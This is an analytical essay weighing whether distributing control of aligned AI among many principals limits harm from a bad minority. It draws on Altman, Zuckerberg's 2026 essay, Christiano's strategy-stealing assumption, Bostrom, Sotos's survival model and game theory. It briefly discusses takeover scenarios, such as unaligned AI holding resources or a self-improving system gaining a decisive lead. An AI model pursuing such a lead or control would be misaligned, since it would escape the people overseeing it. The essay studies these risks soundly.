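# Whether spreading control of AI among many people limits the harm done by a few bad ones

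## The argument and its premises

The distribution argument assumes a world in which very capable AI systems reliably do what the people directing them want. If a great many people and organisations each direct such systems, the argument goes, the few who mean harm can do only a little of it, because the decent majority has the same tools and will use them to defend themselves, outbargain bad actors and police them. The rival position is that one government, one company or a small group of them should keep the strongest systems and guard them closely. The dispute bears on whether AI developers should publish each new model's weights, the learned parameters with which anyone can run and alter it, or sell access through a service where they can watch for misuse.

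### From OpenAI's founding to Meta's essay

Sam Altman gave the best-known short version of the argument in December 2015, when he and Elon Musk announced OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory that planned to share its work with everyone. The journalist Steven Levy asked them: "If I'm Dr. Evil and I use it, won't you be empowering me?" Altman answered that most humans are good and "the collective force of humanity can contain the bad ...", and that a great many AIs would likewise work to stop the occasional bad actor. He added that if the world held one AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, and it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it, nothing could counteract it. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted the exchange in his reply to the two founders, *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015).

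Altman made two claims that need different support. The first is that control of AI is less dangerous when spread among many people than when held by one, which could be true even if both arrangements end badly. The second is that the many will limit how much harm a few bad people do. This claim is much stronger, and the first doesn't support it.

Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, quotes Musk telling Levy that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Musk also hoped that AI would become an extension of each person, as email and phone apps have. Elektor, a technology magazine, concluded that AI would then be as good and as bad for humanity as people already are for each other. That conclusion depends on the unstated premise that multiplying everyone's power by the same factor leaves the balance between harm and protection unchanged.

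OpenAI itself backed away from openness. In an email that Willison (2024) reproduced, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued that if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI proved harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for "someone unscrupulous" with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. When Greenspun asked a friend at the company in 2023 whether he could download the source code, the friend laughed.

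The argument's most prominent advocate since then has been Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. In July 2024 he published a letter alongside the latest of Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone could download. In a passage on deliberate misuse reported by Time, he wrote that as long as everyone has access to similar generations of models, governments and institutions with more computing power "will be able to check bad actors with less compute". His version relies on decent actors having most of the computing power, rather than on most people being decent, as Altman's did.

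Critics disputed both parts of that argument in the same Time article. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, objected that large actors are not all benevolent, and that authoritarian states would use such models to entrench themselves. Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, doubted that superior resources would be enough, because a defender has to stop every attack while an attacker needs to get lucky only once, and because a virus can kill within days while a treatment takes years to deploy. Zuckerberg himself said on a podcast in 2024, according to Fortune (2025), that it might no longer be safe to open-source a model after a significant change in capabilities.

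### The 2026 essay and Newton's reply

The fullest statement of the argument so far is Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (Meta, 10 August 2026). Meta announced a new open model, Muse Glimmer, the same day. Zuckerberg told Axios that he worried more about centralisation than about any specific risk that others discuss.

He argues that because people want incompatible things, any single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others', and so could not be benevolent to everyone. He concludes that safety has to come from a balance of power, modeled on democratic institutions, in which people with competing interests check each other. He illustrates this with three thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win in court while being wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, courts would decide more fairly than they do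 now, when one side often has the better counsel. Someone who alone had superhuman cybersecurity skills could break into almost any system, but if everyone had those skills, people would use them to harden every system. Finally, a business that alone had superintelligence would outcompete all the others, but a market in which everyone had it would be livelier than today's.

The lawyer example works because a trial has a judge, fixed rules and a verdict that the state enforces. When the skill of the two sides cancels out, the merits of the case decide the outcome. Skill does not cancel out in this way when one side wants to release a pathogen and the other wants to stay healthy. The cybersecurity example depends instead on people being able to repair software. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure, and if he is right, defence in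 that domain has an end point. Neither example shows whether defence in other domains has one.

Zuckerberg's argument about misuse relies on defenders being stronger than criminals, whereas his earlier argument relied on equality. He writes that police and armies already have more weapons and intelligence than criminals do, and that with AI the defenders will have more computing power and in some cases better models. He proposes that the leading laboratories give the government engineers and "intermediate training checkpoints" (copies of a model saved before its training ends) so that it can patch critical systems first. This advantage is compatible with spreading AI widely, just as a society can give every citizen a good lawyer and the state a bigger army. But the protection would then come partly from favouring the defender, which raises again Chaudhry's question about who the large actors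 are.

Zuckerberg asks for humility about biological and chemical weapons, since there are few precedents. Bad actors have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He proposes controlling physical materials, speeding up the approval of cures, and adjusting the strategy if harmful examples begin to appear.

He concedes that an AI system that improves itself might get a hundred times more intelligence out of each gigawatt, and so have more intelligence than everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's hardware. His remedy is for several laboratories to develop such systems at about the same time, or for the companies committed to serving individuals to build enough capacity to keep pace while still devoting most of it to their users.

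The reception was mixed at best, and Fortune (2026) reported that critics derided the document as fantastical. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the technology journalist Casey Newton's main objection is that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic or a catastrophic cyberattack. The passage on biology supports this objection. It proposes adjusting after the first harmful examples, which is sensible for harms that start small and recur but fails if the first example is a pandemic.

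Newton overstates the objection slightly, because controls on materials and early access for the government are precautions taken before the harm. But a state would have to carry out both, and neither follows from everybody having superintelligence. The narrower objection, that Zuckerberg relies on something other than distribution to deal with irreversible harm, still stands.

Newton's title comes from the television series *House of the Dragon*, in which one dynasty's monopoly on dragons keeps a brutal peace, and a split that leaves dragons on both sides brings a ruinous civil war. Newton remarks that nobody in the story suggests giving everyone a dragon to make people safer. The story illustrates the worry that a tool far better at burning cities than at shielding them may not get safer as more people own one, though a fictional plot is not evidence for this. Both writers have interests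 at stake. Newton points out that Zuckerberg's policy proposals fit Meta's business closely, and discloses that his own fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor. He also argues that companies cannot yet reliably constrain their most capable agents. This challenges the starting assumption that AI does what its users want, but doesn't address what would follow if the assumption held.

### What the argument assumes about the AI

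A principal here is a person or organisation whose instructions and intentions an AI system acts on. The argument assumes that the systems have what the researcher Paul Christiano calls intent alignment. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, defines an AI as aligned with an operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges. Christiano used the term "intent alignment" with the same definition in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

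Intent alignment places no limits on the user's goals, so a system aligned with a poisoner helps with the poisoning. An aligned system can also cause accidents. Christiano's list of mistakes an aligned AI could make includes overlooking a bad side effect and building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

Zuckerberg uses "alignment" much as Christiano does, since he wants agents to share each person's goals instead of the company's, but he keeps "important legal and safety boundaries". A system with such boundaries will sometimes refuse its user, though if its weights are open, the user can try to remove the boundaries. The demanding version of the distribution argument therefore assumes the attacker has an AI as loyal as the defender's, and claims that the defender still has the advantage. Zuckerberg also suggests that once billions of people trust their agents, the problem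 of aligning AI to individuals will be solved, and that this should be enough for a safe balance of power. Mass adoption would be decent evidence that agents serve their users, but not much evidence about how they affect third parties.

In these discussions, a multipolar world is one in which several or many principals hold comparable AI power and none dominates. The term covers a world of five rival laboratories and a world of billions of people with personal agents, and Zuckerberg hopes for both at once.

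### Four kinds of bad principal

The label "Dr. Evil" covers bad principals with quite different aims. Some would use AI to destroy, dominate or extort, while others would accept grave risks to other people for private gain. A measure that stops one kind may not stop another.

Destroyers, the bad actors who want the damage itself, put the most strain on defence. They don't need to hold territory, make money or survive, so the prospect of losing a war afterwards may not deter them, and being outnumbered matters to them only if the majority can block the attack.

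A would-be ruler has a much harder task. They need a decisive lead, an advantage large enough to take control of everyone else and keep it, and they must compete with others for the money, hardware and allies to get it. The majority's size should make this much more difficult, unless being slightly ahead lets someone grow faster than everyone else.

Extorters would rather be paid than carry out the harm they threaten. Even a majority that could survive the attack may prefer to pay, and each payment encourages the next demand. Whether spreading control limits extortion therefore depends on whether threats remain profitable.

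Alexander thought the real danger came from reckless people who mean no harm. In place of Dr. Evil, he described a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because he skips the testing, and open publication lets him start from Dr. Good's own results. In Alexander's parable, anyone can build a nuclear device from the engine of a Model T Ford, and the device blows up the hemisphere if assembled slightly wrong. Inventors who fear atomic despotism post the instructions to every household, so anyone who makes a mistake while building one could cause the disaster without meaning to.

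Most of Alexander's case concerns AI that escapes its user's control, and he allowed that OpenAI's plan makes the most sense where progress is slow and systems cooperate. But even if AI systems do what their users intend, a reckless company can direct one to run a dangerous experiment. The number of reckless developers can also grow. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argued that openness about source code and science could tighten the race around the time advanced AI arrives, so that no developer could win while using a safety method that slows its work or reduces performance. Under that kind of pressure, ordinary developers start to behave like Dr. Amoral, and the danger may come from the majority.

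*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, one reply to Alexander, argued that governments could find and stop a secret project because the first human-level systems would need so much hardware and so much contact with the outside world. That argument is more persuasive about building the strongest systems than about using ones already released, since some of those, such as Muse Glimmer, run on a personal computer.

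### Madison's version

The hope that rival interests will restrain each other long predates AI. In *The Federalist 10* (1787), one of the essays urging Americans to ratify their constitution, James Madison defined a faction as a group of citizens, majority or minority, whose shared passion or interest runs against the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community. He thought a free society could not remove the causes of faction, so he looked for ways to control its effects. His remedy was to "extend the sphere" by forming a large republic with so many parties and interests that an oppressive combination would seldom form.

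Madison designed that remedy for majorities. He gave minority factions only a couple of sentences, because the majority can outvote them. He granted that such a faction might "convulse the society", but said it could not carry out its violence under constitutional forms. The distribution argument is about minorities, so it relies on the part of Madison's case that he argued least. A vote restrains the losers when a state enforces it, and someone with a pathogen can do harm without winning one. Madison also liked large societies because people with a common motive find it harder there "to discover their own strength, and to act in unison", but a decent majority organising against a threat would have the same difficulty.

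Advocates of balance most often echo a line from *The Federalist 51* (1788), "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Madison was writing about branches of government, and he did not think that having several of them was enough. Each branch needed the legal means to resist the others, and its officers needed personal motives to use them. These defences had to be proportionate to the danger of attack. They were also meant for a government that could already control the governed.

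### The premises

With these pieces in place, the distribution argument comes to six premises.

1. **Bad principals hold a small share of power.** The share that counts is of computing power, money and other means of acting, which may differ a great deal from the share of people. Altman's remark that most humans are good supports this premise only if power is spread fairly evenly among them, or if the large holders are decent.
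2. **The majority can match their moves.** Whatever a bad minority does to gain influence, the rest can do something about as effective with their larger share. Christiano's name for a close relative of this premise is the strategy-stealing assumption.
3. **Defence holds.** When both sides have comparable AI, the majority can afford to protect what it cannot bear to lose. This depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much an attacker must spend, compared with a defender, to succeed in a given domain. One bad domain is enough to break the premise.
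4. **Threats do not pay.** Bad principals cannot get more by threatening harm than their share of power would earn them in ordinary bargaining.
5. **No small lead becomes total.** A principal who pulls slightly ahead, by luck or by a faster cycle of self-improvement, does not end up controlling everyone else. Zuckerberg's passage on self-improving systems admits that this could fail. Alexander, who was otherwise unworried by Dr. Evil, made an exception for the same case: if a well-behaved AI could outgrow the US military before anyone reacted, nobody should be giving Dr. Evil the research.
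6. **The majority does the checking.** People who could defend, monitor and retaliate actually spend the resources, in time and in sufficient concert, though each of them might prefer to leave the expense to somebody else.

The conclusion is that harm stays in proportion to the bad minority's share of power, or falls below it. Let *s* be that share and *D* the damage that bad principals would do if they controlled everything. Actual harm would then be at most *s* × *D*, so a minority with one per cent of the world's AI power would do no more than one per cent of the damage it would do with all of it. Harm could fall below this limit because the majority can pool its resources against particular offenders, as police forces do now.

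The premises protect against different routes to harm. The first two limit how much influence a minority can gather by ordinary means, and the fifth keeps that limit in place over time. The third and fourth are needed because a small amount of power might otherwise be enough to cause great damage or extract a large ransom. Only the sixth describes what the majority will do, rather than what it could do. If one premise fails, the others may still provide protection, so a world could be quite safe from people trying to seize power but still very vulnerable to a single person intent on destruction.

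## How harm grows or shrinks with the number of principals

The limit *s* × *D* assumes that harm rises in proportion to the bad principals' share of power. Petty fraud may work roughly like that, but many harms don't. Spreading control makes harms much rarer if they happen only when bad principals control most of the power, but it can make harms close to certain if they take only one willing person.

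Suppose each principal has a 5% chance of being bad, independently of the rest. If one principal controls everything, the chance of a bad outcome is 5%. If 11 principals share control equally and decide by majority, a bad outcome requires at least six bad principals, and the chance of that is about 6 in a million. But the chance that the group contains at least one bad principal is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%, and with 101 principals it rises to 99.4%.

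| Principals | Average bad share | Standard deviation of the share | Chance of a bad majority | Chance of at least one bad principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 21.8 points | 5% | 5% |
| 11 | 5% | 6.6 points | about 6 in a million | 43% |
| 101 | 5% | 2.2 points | practically zero | 99.4% |

Adding principals doesn't change the average share who are bad, but it reduces the variation around that average, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of principals. With a single ruler, the bad share is either zero or 100%, whereas with 101 principals it is almost always between 1% and 10%.

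Whether less variation is good depends on how harm rises with the bad share. If harm rises with the square of the share, so that each extra slice of bad power does more damage than the one before, expected harm falls from 5% of *D* with one principal to 0.7% with 11 and 0.3% with 101. If harm is strictly proportional, it stays at 5% of *D* however many principals there are. If the first bad principal does most of the damage, expected harm goes up with every principal added. (Mathematicians know the general rule as Jensen's inequality.)

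The size of the harm matters as well as its probability. A bad sole ruler could do all of *D*, while a lone attacker might do a much smaller amount, *d*. If further attackers add nothing to *d*, 101 principals are worse than one ruler only if *d* is more than about 5% of *D*. Someone who fears tyranny more than terrorism is in effect assuming that *d* is well below that, which is reasonable for bombs but much less safe for pandemics.

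### Dividing power and copying it

Suppose the principals in the example hold equal shares of the available computing power. The total is fixed at any given moment, so dividing it among more principals leaves each with less. If an attack needs 20% of the total, three of 11 principals would have to work together, and the chance that at least three are bad is 1.5%. With 101 principals, the attack needs 21 bad ones, and the chance of having that many is about one in 40 million.

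Division works this well because 20% is far above the average bad share of 5%. Now suppose the attack needs only 0.5% of the stock. Each of 101 holders has about 1%, so any of them can carry it out alone. If the stock is split among 1,001 holders, none has enough alone, but about 50 of them will be bad, and any six of those have enough between them. Protection then depends on how hard it is for bad principals to find and trust each other. Madison pointed out that people in large societies find it hard to act in unison, which helps the decent majority here.

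Copying an AI model gives each new holder its full capability without reducing anyone else's. Sunnetci (2026), in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power*, reports that Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and can run offline on a computer with a single consumer graphics card. Each new holder adds another chance of misuse without making misuse any harder.

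Publishing a model's weights spreads the model but leaves most of the hardware where it was. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, objects that Zuckerberg wants to distribute models but doesn't discuss who owns the machines. Four companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, reportedly own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Meta is trying to catch up with them. If AI power depends on hardware, a billion people with personal agents are far from being a billion equal principals, and the reassuring figures for large groups don't apply to them. But Zuckerberg's argument about misuse depends on this same inequality, which protects against small bad actors as long as the large holders are decent.

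Shares of computing power can also change hands quickly. In the essay Meta published, Zuckerberg proposes a free service for everyone and an auction for those who want to pay for more. An attacker with enough money could therefore rent far more than an equal share for the week they need it. Better software also reduces the share an attack requires. If the hundredfold efficiency gain Zuckerberg imagines also reached attackers, an attack that used to need 20% of the stock would need 0.2%. Dividing the stock equally among 101 holders would have made the original attack extremely unlikely, but any one of them would have enough computing power for the more efficient version.

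### Weakest links and best shots

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out how individual efforts combine to protect a group. He imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so the least careful citizen determines how safe everyone is. He called this the weakest-link case. In his best-shot case, several anti-missile batteries around a city fire at one incoming missile, and a single hit saves everybody.

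More principals make a weakest-link defence, such as a dike, worse because someone is more likely to neglect their stretch. They make a best-shot defence better, by the same arithmetic that makes lone attackers dangerous. If each of 101 principals has a 5% chance of finding a cure, the chance that at least one finds it is 99.4%. Zuckerberg's claim that open-source software is more secure because more people can spot its flaws is a best-shot argument. It is a good argument about finding flaws but a weaker one about fixing them, because every owner has to install the repair and an intruder may need only one machine whose owner didn't. Similarly, one laboratory can discover a vaccine, but protecting a population requires producing and giving millions of doses.

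Spreading control of AI works worst when any one person can launch an attack but defence depends on everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that a nuclear explosion could be set off with only common materials, such as a piece of metal, some glass and an electric current. He calls the people who would use such a device even if they would suffer greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states have only a limited ability to prevent crimes and to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that some belong to the residual.

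In Bostrom's case, the harm depends on the number of destroyers and hardly on their share of the population. If one person in a million were a destroyer, the world would still have about 8,000 of them. But Bostrom's claim is conditional, and his easy nuclear weapon is hypothetical. Whether any real cyber or biological attack comes close to it is an empirical question.

Bostrom's remedies include much more intensive preventive policing. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied that societies could also reduce the number of would-be destroyers through deradicalisation, and could map possible technologies in advance to identify the dangerous ones. Halving the number of destroyers from 8,000 would help, but 4,000 would remain. If they act independently and rarely, the expected wait for the first attack would roughly double.

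### Sotos's model of how long a civilisation lasts

That waiting time is the subject of a model by the physician John Sotos. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, wanted to estimate how long civilisations survive once biotechnology gives many individuals the means to end them. He used two quantities. *E* is the number of people, groups or states with the means to end civilisation, and *P* is the probability that any one of them uses those means in a given year. If they act independently and the first use is final, the probability that civilisation survives *y* years is

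(1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*).

Setting this to one half and solving for *y* gives a median survival time of about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years when *P* is small. With ten times as many capable actors, the median survival time falls to a tenth, unless each actor also becomes a tenth as likely to act.

Sotos put *E* at about two today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. For the median time to collapse to be at least 1,000 years, each leader's annual probability of acting could be no more than 0.035%. He then asked how far biotechnology might raise *E*. A search of the medical database PubMed for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015 found about 1.5 million distinct author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. He acknowledges that very few of these people could engineer a dangerous organism, but he thought a few innovations could bring *E* to 10,000. If each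 of the 10,000 had a one in ten million chance per year of acting, the median would be 700 years, but the probability of collapse would reach 1% after about ten years. With a million capable actors, *P* would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk to 1% per decade, which he thinks human nature may not allow.

The formula is sound, but its inputs are guesses. Nobody has measured *P*, and publishing papers on genetic techniques takes far less capability than making a weapon and delivering it to the whole world. Sotos counts only actors who can do all of that, and he notes that good defences would lower *E*. The model therefore doesn't establish that wide access to biotechnology is fatal. It does show that anyone who expects *E* to rise a thousandfold without raising the risk has to explain what will make *P* fall a thousandfold.

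Sotos's result also depends heavily on the assumption that the first attack ends everything. He contrasts it with an earlier model by Joshua Cooper, in which each of ten billion people has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. Cooper found that humanity lasted 8,000 years on average before extinction. Taken at face value, however, his inputs imply about a thousand attacks in the first year, so the survivors for most of that time can only be a small remnant, with too few people to produce many attackers or sustain a civilisation.

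### Well-meaning principals add risk too

Sotos's *P* covers folly and accidents as well as malice. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a group can take harmful actions too often even if every member is altruistic. It considers an initiative that affects everybody and that any member of the group can take alone. Each member estimates whether the initiative would do good on balance, and acts if it seems that it would. The member who most overestimates its value then decides for the whole group. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins from the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

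Suppose an initiative would do one unit of harm, and each person's estimate of its value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. With one decision-maker, the initiative goes ahead 16% of the time. With 11 who judge independently and can each act alone, it goes ahead 85% of the time, although nobody wants to do harm and most of them judge correctly.

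Effective Altruism Concepts' *unilateralist's curse* gives examples such as leaks about weapons technology, one country's use of geoengineering against climate change, and the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Publishing a model's weights fits the pattern. If five laboratories have similar models and four of them think publication too dangerous, the fifth can publish anyway, and nobody can recall the copies. The curse can therefore affect the decision to spread AI as well as what people later do with it.

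Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position give some weight to what the others think, for example by deliberating or voting first. The blog post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that their paper concedes the principle doesn't clearly pass when tested against history. The objection has force because the same arithmetic applies to good initiatives that most people wrongly reject. Eleven independent judges are much more likely than one to include somebody who goes ahead with an unpopular but valuable experiment, and deferring to the others would often stop that person. The case for conformity is strongest when a mistake would be large and permanent. When society can reverse the experiments, it is worth accepting a few mistaken ones to get the good ones.

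### Agreement among principals, some of whom lie

Distributed computing offers a more encouraging result. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease imagined generals who must agree by messenger on whether to attack or retreat. Some of the generals are traitors, who may tell different people different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that the loyal generals can always reach agreement if fewer than a third of the generals are traitors, but that no procedure based on ordinary messages is guaranteed to work if a third or more are.

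The one-third limit is easiest to see with a commander and two lieutenants. Suppose the first lieutenant is ordered to attack, but the second tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying, or the commander is a traitor who gave them different orders. The first lieutenant cannot tell which, so he has to attack in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, the second lieutenant has to retreat for the same reason, and the two loyal officers do opposite things. With a fourth general, the loyal generals can compare enough messages to agree despite one traitor. The limit disappears if the generals can sign their messages in a way nobody can forge.

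In the 5% example, a group of 11 principals can tolerate three traitors, and the chance of four or more is about 0.16%. A group of 101 can tolerate 33, and the chance of more than that is practically zero. A large group with a small bad minority is therefore robust for tasks such as keeping a shared record or agreeing to cut off an offender.

The traitors in the Byzantine generals theorem can only lie or stay silent. They can't kill the other generals. The theorem guarantees that the loyal generals settle on the same plan, but not that the plan succeeds. In a group of 101 principals, 33 liars could not prevent the other 68 from agreeing on a quarantine, but one liar might be enough to start the epidemic.

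### When principals are not independent

All of these probabilities assume that principals turn bad independently. Suppose instead that each principal still has a 5% chance of being bad, but one of those five percentage points comes from a shared cause that would turn them all bad at once. With 11 principals, the chance of a bad majority rises from 6 in a million to just over 1%, and adding more principals won't bring it below 1%. The chance of at least one bad principal falls a little, from 43% to 37%, because bad principals now occur together more often. Shared causes therefore weaken distribution mainly as protection against a bad majority, where it had looked strongest.

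An ideology could turn many principals bad at once. If a movement persuades a tenth of a population to support persecution, those people change in the same period and not independently of each other. They also find each other easily because they already belong to the same organisation, so dividing control no longer protects against harms that require bad principals to pool their shares.

If most defenders run the same AI model, they may also all miss the same flaw in their networks, even though each copy works faithfully for its user. Zuckerberg recognises part of this problem in his essay, where he says the balance would be stronger with several leading laboratories whose models have different values and can check each other.

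Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, raised a more basic problem on the day Zuckerberg's essay appeared. Shimabukuro (2026), who summarised the reactions for the online *ETC Journal*, reports that Goertzel shared Zuckerberg's goal but argued that balancing power among a system's users leaves open who controls the system. If everyone's agent runs on Meta's machines under Meta's licences, an arrangement Goertzel called "home ownership in a company town", people have access but the company keeps the power.

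In the worked example, if one company can redirect or switch off all billion agents, then for the purpose of preventing tyranny there is one principal, and the chance of a bad ruler is back at 5%. If five independent companies each run a fifth of the agents, the chance that most of the companies are bad is about 0.12%. This improvement comes from having five companies, and the billion users add to it only if they can leave or run their agents themselves.

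Open weights partly address Goertzel's concern, since Meta can't switch off a copy of Muse Glimmer that runs offline on somebody's own computer, but this is also true of a poisoner's copy. Moving control from the company to its users protects people better against a bad company but less well against a bad user, so whether to do this depends again on how much damage one user can do.

Selection can also make bad people more common among those with power than in the population. Suppose 5% of people are bad, and bad people are ten times as likely as decent ones to compete for sole control. They would make up about 34% of the candidates. Giving everyone the same AI removes that contest and brings the bad share of holders back to 5%, an advantage of distribution that the simple example misses. The advantage shrinks if the dangerous part still takes money, skill or effort to acquire, because those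 who make the effort may be the ones who want to use it. Sotos considers the extreme case of a person who learns the technology specifically to end civilisation. For that person *P* is 1, and the median survival time in his model drops to zero, however harmless everyone else is.

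## Whether a majority can match whatever a minority does

If bad principals start with 1% of the world's AI power and have a way to gain more that nobody else can use, their share will grow. The distribution argument therefore needs its second premise, that the majority can match whatever a minority does to gain influence. The reasoning behind this premise comes from the mathematics of board games.

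### From Hex to coalitions

In the game of Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could place a stone anywhere, then ignore it and follow that strategy as if moving second. If the strategy required a cell the first player had already taken, they could play in any other cell, because an extra stone is never a disadvantage in Hex. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. Since Hex cannot end in a draw, the first player must have one.

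Game theorists call this a strategy-stealing argument. It proves that the first player can always win but doesn't show how, and it doesn't involve watching an opponent and copying their moves. It works only if both players have the same moves available and an extra move never hurts. It fails in chess because having to move is sometimes worse than being able to pass.

Jessica Taylor used a similar appeal to symmetry in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her games, all players choose their actions at the same time, and those actions determine how they divide one unit of something valuable. The games are symmetric, so no player has a built-in advantage. The division can also depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows.

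Suppose one of 100 players is hostile. The other 99 learn the hostile player's policy, which may include random choices, and each follows it independently. All 100 players are now following the same policy in a symmetric game, so each can expect 1% and the coalition of 99 can expect 99%, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. If the hostile group has several members, the majority splits into groups of the same size, and each group adopts the hostile group's joint policy.

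Taylor proved that, for any whole number *k* above one, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the expected total. The guarantee rises in steps, so a coalition with 60% of the players can be sure of only half. A commenter on her post pointed out that in some games a coalition with nearly two-thirds of the players cannot get more than half.

In one example, five people have $2 each, and each chooses red or blue. Everyone who chose the more popular colour then pays $1 to each person who chose the other. Two partners who always choose different colours come out ahead whatever the other three do, who start with $6 of the $10 and end with at most $5. Having to divide the majority into whole groups the size of the minority makes no difference against a hostile 1%, because the other 99% divides evenly into 99 such groups.

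A majority that coordinates can get much more than its proportional share. In another of Taylor's games, each player picks a number, say from 1 to 100, and those who picked the most popular number split the prize. A bare majority that secretly agrees on a random number will always pick the most popular one, and each outsider has a 1% chance of guessing it. The outsiders together can therefore expect at most 1% of the prize.

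That plan depends on secrecy, and Taylor noted that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Buck, Babyak and colleagues (2024), in *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker*, distinguish coalitions with full communication from those with partial communication, because how much a coalition can win from a lone opponent may depend on how fully its members communicate. Taylor's 99% result is more robust, because the 99 groups act independently and have no shared secret to protect.

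### Christiano's assumption

Taylor acknowledged a gap between her theorem and real competition, where the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location. A plan that works for one group may be useless to another until somebody adapts it, and she didn't think it was obvious how to do that.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) imagined that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. He assumed that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would capture about as much flexible influence. By "flexible" he meant influence that people can decide how to use later, such as money or computing power.

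The assumption is most plausible for ordinary ways of getting rich. If one AI system makes money by trading, another can trade in the same way and put the proceeds into a different account. It is also plausible for strategies that rely on finding allies with the same values, as long as the group doing the matching has at least as many potential allies. This lets a majority match a minority, but not the other way round. Christiano was less sure about politics, where obscure parliamentary rules might favour one set of values in a way that others can't imitate. He admitted that he had no clean argument for the assumption and that it "isn't really true", but he thought it was close enough to be a useful starting point.

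The strategy-stealing assumption is only that the majority has some strategy as good as the minority's. Because of the word "stealing", many readers have thought that the majority should wait to see what the minority does and then copy it, and they reasonably object that a copier always moves too late. In the discussion under his post, Christiano explained that he imagined one AI using whatever procedure the other had used to find its plan, rather than observing the other and copying it. Wei Dai, the most persistent critic in that discussion, suggested calling this "strategy matching". On this reading, the majority can do equally well without discovering a secret plan, provided its own AI is as good at planning.

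Dai also noticed that people move from this assumption to a stronger one, that a proportional share of influence is enough for a good outcome. The argument for distributing control of AI can't rely on the stronger assumption, because a well-meaning majority might keep 99% of the world's money and computing power and still lose a billion people to an epidemic.

### When the minority is human

In the distribution argument, the hostile 1% are people whose AI systems are as loyal and capable as everyone else's. This is in some ways a more natural case than Christiano's. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, who summarised Christiano's post, found it hard to see how humans would hold 99% of resources if they had failed to align AI, because he would expect the unaligned systems to hold most of them.

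Christiano listed eleven ways his assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people might be able to build clever AI but not AI that pursues its builders' goals, so only the AI's goals would benefit. This problem disappears when everyone's AI is aligned. Another is that values change from one generation to the next, but this affects the descendants of both sides. He also mentions the odd possibility that civilisations like ours exist in simulations, but he doesn't think it clearly favours anyone. He worries a little that institutions might acquire agendas of their own, which matters here mainly if ruthless organisations are easier to build than decent ones.

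Most of the rest still apply, though some change when the hostile party is human. Threats to destroy things unless others pay are a matter of bargaining. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, sorted the failures by cause: some goals are easier to gather influence for than others, people want many things besides influence, and conflict and accidents can shrink the total available to everyone.

### Spending, unity and persuasion

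People spend most of what they have on living, but a bad principal may be willing to spend everything on gaining power. Suppose the bad 1% invest all their resources in future influence while the other 99% invest a tenth of theirs. The majority then invests 9.9% of the world's resources, and the bad principals' share of all investment is 1 ÷ (1 + 9.9), or about 9%. Christiano gives the same example and rounds the share to 10%.

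| Bad principals' share of resources | Their share of influence if the majority invests everything | If the majority invests half | If the majority invests a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 53% |

The effect is tolerable if the bad minority is very small, but it becomes alarming as the minority grows. If the majority invests only a tenth of its resources, bad principals who hold one eleventh of the total and invest all of it end up with half the influence.

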